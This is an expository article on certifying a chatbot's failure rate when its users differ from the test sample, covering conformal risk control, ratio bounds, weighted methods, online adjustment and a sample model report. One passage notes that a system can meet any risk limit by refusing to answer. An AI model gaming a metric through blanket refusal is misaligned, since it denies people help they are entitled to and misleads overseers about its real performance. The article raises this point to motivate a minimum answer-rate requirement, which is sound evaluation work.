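The proof needs exchangeability to justify the equals sign. In the running example, support conversations make up 5% of the graded ones, but the next conversation has a 20% chance of being one, so the two sides differ. Because the first test contained only 22 failures, the rule would leave the filter off, and the assistant would fail in 0.51% of conversations.

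Even when conversations are exchangeable, this guarantee is weaker than one with a stated confidence level. It holds only on average over repeated runs of the whole procedure, including drawing the sample, so any one sample may produce a filter that lets through more than 0.4%. To claim 0.4% with 95% confidence, the exact binomial limit allows at most 29 failures in 10,000.

The method also stops working if a stricter filter can cause failures, for example when the company counts turning away someone in distress as a failure. Evaluators who try many settings may then pick one that looks safe by luck. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, prove that the rule still roughly works with enough data. But with 100 settings and 10,000 conversations, their basic bound adds 1.78 percentage points to the target, more than four times the company's limit.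 They also derive a tighter bound for outcomes that vary little. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, drops the condition on the filter and instead requires the procedure that chooses it to be stable, but still assumes exchangeability.

Chatbot developers can already use methods of this kind. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings to choose a cutoff on an automated toxicity score. Its guarantee holds even if the automated scores match human ratings poorly, but it assumes that the prompts are drawn independently from the population of interest, which stops being true when the users change.

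### Bounds for a different mix of users

If each kind of conversation fails as often in use as in the test, evaluators can bound the failure rate in use from the difference between the two mixes. One measure of that difference is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in share:

$$D = \tfrac12\big(|50-70| + |30-25| + |20-5|\big) = 20 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The failure rate in use can exceed the rate in the test by at most $D$, because in the worst case every conversation in the extra 20 points fails. In the running example, that gives a limit of 20.22%, or 20.31% if we start from the binomial upper limit. Neither is useful to the company. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a total variation bound for their whole procedure that is even looser, because it adds up a distance for every graded case. With 10,000 cases, a distance of 0.01 points for each would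 push the bound past 100%.

A bound based on ratios does much better. If no kind of conversation is more than $M$ times as common in use as in the test, then

$$\sum_x p(x)\,m(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,w(x)\,m(x) \le M \sum_x q(x)\,m(x),$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the shares in use and in the test, $w$ is their ratio and $m$ is the failure rate. The largest ratio in the example is 4, for support conversations, so the limit is 4 × 0.22%, or 0.88%. To allow for chance, the evaluators multiply the binomial upper limit of 0.314% by 4 instead and get about 1.26%, with 95% confidence.

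The rate would reach the 0.88% bound if all 22 failures had occurred in support conversations, where each failure counts four times. Only ten did, so the true rate is lower. Evaluators don't need to know which group the failures came from to calculate the bound, so it still holds if they sort some failures into the wrong group.

Ratios suit rare failures because the allowance for different users shrinks with the failure rate. If the assistant failed a tenth as often in every group, the ratio bound would fall from 0.88% to 0.088%, while the additive bound would barely change, from 20.22% to 20.02%. A company can therefore use the ratio bound to plan a test. To keep the bound under 0.4% when the largest ratio is 4, it needs a binomial limit under 0.1%. A test of 10,000 conversations meets that limit if no more than four fail.

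The ratio bound quickly becomes useless when an important group has few samples. In the test with only 50 support conversations, the largest ratio is 40, so the expected failure rate of 0.13% gives a limit of more than 5%.

### Weighted conformal methods

Evaluators who know the ratio for every kind of case can use all the ratios instead of only the largest. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this for conformal prediction, a method that gives each new case a range of values meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The ordinary method makes the range wide enough to cover, say, 90% of the model's errors on past cases. The weighted method counts each past error in proportion to how common that kind of case is in the new population relative to the old one.

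They tested it on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, aiming for ranges that contain the true value 90% of the time. After they changed the mix of cases, the ordinary ranges contained it only 82.2% of the time. Weighting with the true ratios raised this to 90.8%, but results for individual samples varied more because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size.

Angelopoulos and colleagues extend this to risk control. For a new conversation of kind $x$, the evaluators choose the least strict filter for which

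$$\frac{\sum_i w(X_i)\,L_i(\lambda) + w(x)}{\sum_i w(X_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha .$$

The new conversation again counts as a failure, this time with its own weight. In the first test, the weighted failures add up to 51. The limit for a support conversation, which has a weight of 4, is 36, so the company would have to turn the filter on and make it strict enough to catch, say, four of the ten support failures. The rule that did not account for the change of users would have left the filter off.

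Weighting restores the original guarantee for the new population if the weights are correct. But evaluators usually have to estimate the weights, and Angelopoulos and colleagues left that case for future research. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) also notes that the weighted method needs ratios that are known exactly or approximated closely.

An evaluator who doesn't trust any estimate of the mix can ask for a guarantee that holds for many mixes at once. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) gives one for a chosen family of shifts, including separate control for overlapping groups. If the assistant fails in at most 0.4% of conversations in every group, it meets the limit under any mix of those groups. This requires a much larger sample from each group. Even if none of the 500 tested support conversations had failed, the upper bound on that group's failure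 rate would be 0.6%, and the company would need about 750 conversations without a failure to claim 0.4%.

### What estimated weights add to the bound

Lou and Luo derive a bound that allows for errors in the weights. For a system that either fails or does not, the failure rate in use is, with a chosen confidence, at most

$$\alpha + \Delta_w\,\Delta_s + \Delta_{\text{shift}} + \eta .$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the average error in the weights, and $\Delta_s$ is half the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates across kinds of case. The term $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ measures how much the failure rate changes for the same kind of case, and $\eta$ allows for chance. The evaluators must estimate the weights on separate data, and the weights must have a maximum.

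Errors in the weights matter only to the extent that the failure rate varies with the kind of case. Suppose the company ignores the change in its users and gives every conversation a weight of 1. The true weights are 0.71, 1.2 and 4, so the average error is 0.40. Failure rates run from 0.1% to 2%, and half that gap is 0.95 points. Multiplying the average error by half the gap gives 0.38 points, compared with an actual error of 0.29 points. If the assistant failed equally often with everyone, the product would be zero however wrong the weights were.

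Evaluators can estimate $\Delta_s$ from graded cases, but they can't calculate $\Delta_w$ without the true weights, and they need grades from the new population to measure $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$. The chance term is also too large for rare failures. At best, it shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the effective sample size. For the first test, that quantity is about 1.2 points.

Lou and Luo also propose a method for choosing the threshold. It simulates many randomly reweighted versions of the graded sample and picks a threshold that meets the target in 95% of them, or picks none. They compared it with two methods that don't account for the change in population and with weighted conformal risk control. The table shows how often the risk at the chosen threshold exceeded the target, which should happen in at most 5% of trials.

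| Method | Simulation, 10 cases | Simulation, 250 cases | Wealth from satellite images | Clothing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, ignores the shift | 28.2% | 100% | 29.0% | 100% |
| Confidence bound, ignores the shift | 5.7% | 100% | 26.4% | 100% |
| Weighted conformal risk control | 13.2% | 43.7% | 18.7% | 45.0% |
| Lou and Luo's method | 0% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 6.5% |

With ten cases, the confidence bound looks almost acceptable because its safety margin is wide enough to cover the change in population. With 100 cases, both methods that ignore the shift failed in nearly every trial, as the big data paradox predicts. Lou and Luo's method returned no threshold in 93% of the trials with ten cases, which seems right given so little data.

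Weighted conformal risk control missed the target in almost half of the trials in two columns, although its average risk was on target. A company that releases one assistant after one test should therefore not rely on a guarantee about average risk.

The clothing experiment also shows that estimated weights can be wrong without producing any of the warning signs. When Lou and Luo gave the classifier that estimates the weights less information about each image, the weights came out too even and the method missed its target in 28% of trials, yet the effective sample size stayed near 80% of the actual sample size. All these experiments had target risks of 10% or 40%, so they are weak evidence about failures as rare as the assistant's.

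### Certifying a system that may refuse

As Chen and colleagues point out, a system can meet any risk limit by declining to answer. If refusals don't count as failures, turning away everyone who sought support would lower the assistant's failure rate to 0.11% of all conversations, but would leave a fifth of them unanswered. A useful promise therefore also includes a minimum share of requests that the system will answer.

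*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies promises that at most a share $\alpha$ of a system's answers are wrong and that the system answers at least a share $\beta$ of questions from the new population. Checking the answers requires graded cases, but ungraded questions from the new population are enough to measure how many the system would answer. If the evidence is insufficient, the procedure returns a refusal instead of a certificate.

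They prove that no procedure can work in general if evaluators know only a maximum for the weights. However many cases the evaluators collect, there is some situation in which the system comfortably meets the guarantee, yet any procedure that rarely issues false certificates fails to certify it at least half the time. The proof covers one guarantee, that the system answers at least half the questions and at most half of its answers are wrong. It rules out a universal method but does not establish how hard it would be to certify a 0.4% limit.

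Certification becomes possible again if evaluators divide the cases beforehand into a fixed number of groups, such as the three kinds of conversation in the running example, and assume that the weight is constant within each group. This assumption can be wrong. Liu and colleagues simulated a case in which it was, and their procedure issued false certificates.

When the assumption holds, the procedure is safe but rarely issues a certificate. In an audit of 1,024 simulated settings, the version that estimated the weights issued certificates in eight settings, while a version given the true weights issued them in 583. None of these certificates were false. A naive method that treated its estimates as exact issued certificates in all 1,024 settings, and in 662 of them its certificates were false significantly more often than allowed.

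In one of these settings, the procedure with estimated weights needed about a million cases to certify reliably, 64 times as many as the version with known weights. Liu and colleagues warn that the two versions also differ in other ways, so estimating the weights may not account for the whole difference. Dividing the cases into finer groups makes certification harder. In a related experiment with about a million cases, the procedure always certified with four groups, did so 72% of the time with eight, and never did with 16 or more. An evaluator who divides conversations by topic, language and plan would soon have more than 16 groups.

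The number of graded cases required also depends on how far a system's risk falls below the promised limit. In simulations, halving that margin roughly quadrupled the number required. If a company's assistant only just meets the limit, improving the assistant may well be cheaper than proving that it passes.

Liu and colleagues then tested the procedure on real question-answering data. They calibrated on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and sought a guarantee that, for questions about news articles, at most 10% of answers would be wrong and at least 60% of questions would be answered. The procedure gave no guarantee in any of the 2,000 runs with two language models. Grades for the news questions later showed that this was correct, because at a 10% error rate one model could have answered only about 5% of the questions and the other about 21%. With the weaker model, the naive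 method gave the guarantee in 99.9% of runs, and about 28% of the answers it let through were wrong.

This test shows that the procedure can decline to certify a system when it should, but it included no good system on real data for the procedure to certify. Each refusal was reported with the check that failed, in this case the error limit. That is worth copying, because the right response depends on which check failed and why. If the share of questions answered is uncertain, the evaluators can collect more ungraded questions. If the error rate is uncertain, they need more grades, and if it is clearly too high, more data won't help.

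### Adjusting after release

A company that grades conversations as they happen can also adjust its filter continually. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, study rules that set an upper limit for the risk score of each reply, check whether the score exceeded it, and become more cautious after a miss and slightly less cautious after a success:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

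Here $\alpha$ is the target share of misses, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A lower $\alpha_t$ makes the next limit more cautious. Over $T$ replies, the share of misses differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha) + \gamma}{T\gamma},$$

and this holds for any sequence of prompts, with no assumption about exchangeability.

The result is less useful for rare failures. With a target of 0.4% and a step size of 0.005, the average after 10,000 replies could still be two percentage points off, and guaranteeing that it is within 0.1 points takes about 200,000 graded replies. The theorem also covers only the long-run average. A rule can reach that average by being far too cautious one week and too lax the next, or by failing one group much more often than the others. Since the rule adjusts in response to its misses, it also can't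 support a promised failure rate before release.

Opoku and Banahene tested a method that gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one and falls back on recent prompts when few do. They used simulated data and outputs from two small language models on knowledge questions and toxic prompts. Every method with online updates reached its long-run target, as the theory requires. Weighting by similarity did not consistently beat simple rules that used only recent cases, and an existing method that combines several step sizes did as well or better in most settings. A company should probably start with a simple rule that uses only recent cases.

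The weights do affect how well a rule performs at a given moment. For a fixed $\alpha$, the chance of a miss can exceed the target by up to twice the weighted average total variation distance between past and current risks. Opoku and Banahene relate this penalty to how far the prompts have drifted, but their formula contains an unknown constant, and they say it can't serve as a certificate.

### When a whole group is missing

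None of these methods can supply evidence about people who are absent from the sample. Suppose the 10,000 tested conversations include no support seekers, and the evaluators find 7 failures in 7,000 conversations about general work and 6 in 3,000 with students. These groups contribute 0.11 percentage points to the failure rate in use. If $m$ is the unknown failure rate in support conversations, the overall rate is

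$$0.11\% + 0.2 \times m .$$

Since $m$ could be anything from 0 to 100%, the overall rate could be anything from 0.11% to 20.11%. Further tests of general work and student use would make the 0.11% more precise but leave the range about as wide.

Rescaling the other groups' weights to add up to 100% would hide this gap by implicitly assuming that support seekers encounter failures as often as everyone else. It is better to state an assumption about the missing group and show what follows from it.

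| Assumption about support conversations | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| None | 0.11% to 20.11% |
| They fail at least as often as students' conversations, but in no more than 5% of cases | 0.15% to 1.11% |
| They fail between one and ten times as often as students' conversations | 0.15% to 0.51% |
| They fail between one and five times as often as students' conversations | 0.15% to 0.31% |

The company would release the assistant under the last assumption but not under the others. To find where the decision changes, the evaluators set the overall rate equal to 0.4% and solve for $m$, which gives 1.45%, or about seven times the students' failure rate. The debate can then focus on whether support conversations fail more often than that. Failure rates from an earlier model or a similar product would help answer that question.

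The flip point depends on how common support conversations are. If the other two groups keep their five-to-three ratio, it moves as follows.

| Support conversations' share of use | Failure rate at which the company's limit is reached |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 15% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 1.45% |
| 25% | 1.2% |

These figures treat the two measured rates as exact. If we instead use a 97.5% upper limit for each, so that both limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, the tested groups could contribute up to about 0.23 points. The flip point at a 20% share then drops from 1.45% to about 0.83%. A random sample of about 360 support conversations with no failures would show with 95% confidence that the group's failure rate is below 0.83%, and the combined claim would have at least 90% confidence. At the true failure rate of 2%, such a sample would contain about seven failures, and the company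 would learn that it couldn't make the promise.

The same calculation works when only part of a group is missing. If half of the support conversations are missing from the log, the flip point is the 0.9% calculated earlier, which is less than half the failure rate in the logged support conversations. The evaluators can therefore advise against release without knowing the failure rate in the missing conversations, unless someone has a good reason to think that people who guard their privacy experience far fewer failures.

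### A model report

In this model report, the company states the limit that the first test supports and declines to make the promise it wanted to make.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant fails in at most 1.6% of conversations, with 95% confidence, if the assumptions below hold. Our best estimate is 0.51%. We do not claim that the assistant meets our limit of 0.4%. |
| Target population | All conversations that people with a declared age of 18 or over start on our individual plans from 1 February to 25 April 2027. Each counts once. |
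| Exclusions | The target excludes business accounts, other companies' software and harm to people who are not users. It includes people who do not share their data, but our log omits them. |
| Test | We drew 10,000 conversations at random from the log and found 22 failures: 7 in general work, 5 with students and 10 with people seeking support. |
| Weights | 0.71 for general work, 1.2 for students and 4 for support, from account records and a survey of all account holders. The limit allows for a support weight of up to 5. |
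| Effective sample size | About 3,030 for the failure rate. Only 500 of the tested conversations involved support. |
| Assumptions | Each kind of conversation fails as often in use as in the test, including among people who do not share their data. Reviewers recognised every failure. |
| Sensitivity | Suppose half of the support conversations are missing from the log. The limit still holds unless the assistant fails in more than 6.3% of them. |
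| Expiry date | 25 April 2027, or the next change to the model, its instructions or its tools, if that comes first. |
| Withdrawal | We will withdraw the claim if support exceeds 25% of conversations, if a random audit of 2,000 new conversations finds more than 22 failures, or if a second review finds failures that the first one missed. |

The 1.6% limit comes from the ratio bound. The company expects support conversations to make up 15% to 25% of use. At 25%, they would be five times as common as in the test, so the limit is 5 × 0.314%, or 1.57%. A bell-curve approximation around the weighted estimate would give a limit of about 0.72% at the expected mix, but ten support failures account for most of the weighted estimate. The ratio bound is looser but doesn't depend on the approximation.

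The audit threshold has a similar basis. At the estimated rate of 0.51%, about ten of 2,000 new conversations should fail. If more than 22 do, the audit's upper limit exceeds 1.6%, so the audit alone no longer supports the claim. An audit of the log would still miss people who don't share their data, and the company should recalculate the sensitivity figure if more users opt out.

The report should also explain why the company doesn't make a stronger claim. The company's best estimate is already above 0.4%, so a larger sample is unlikely to change the decision.
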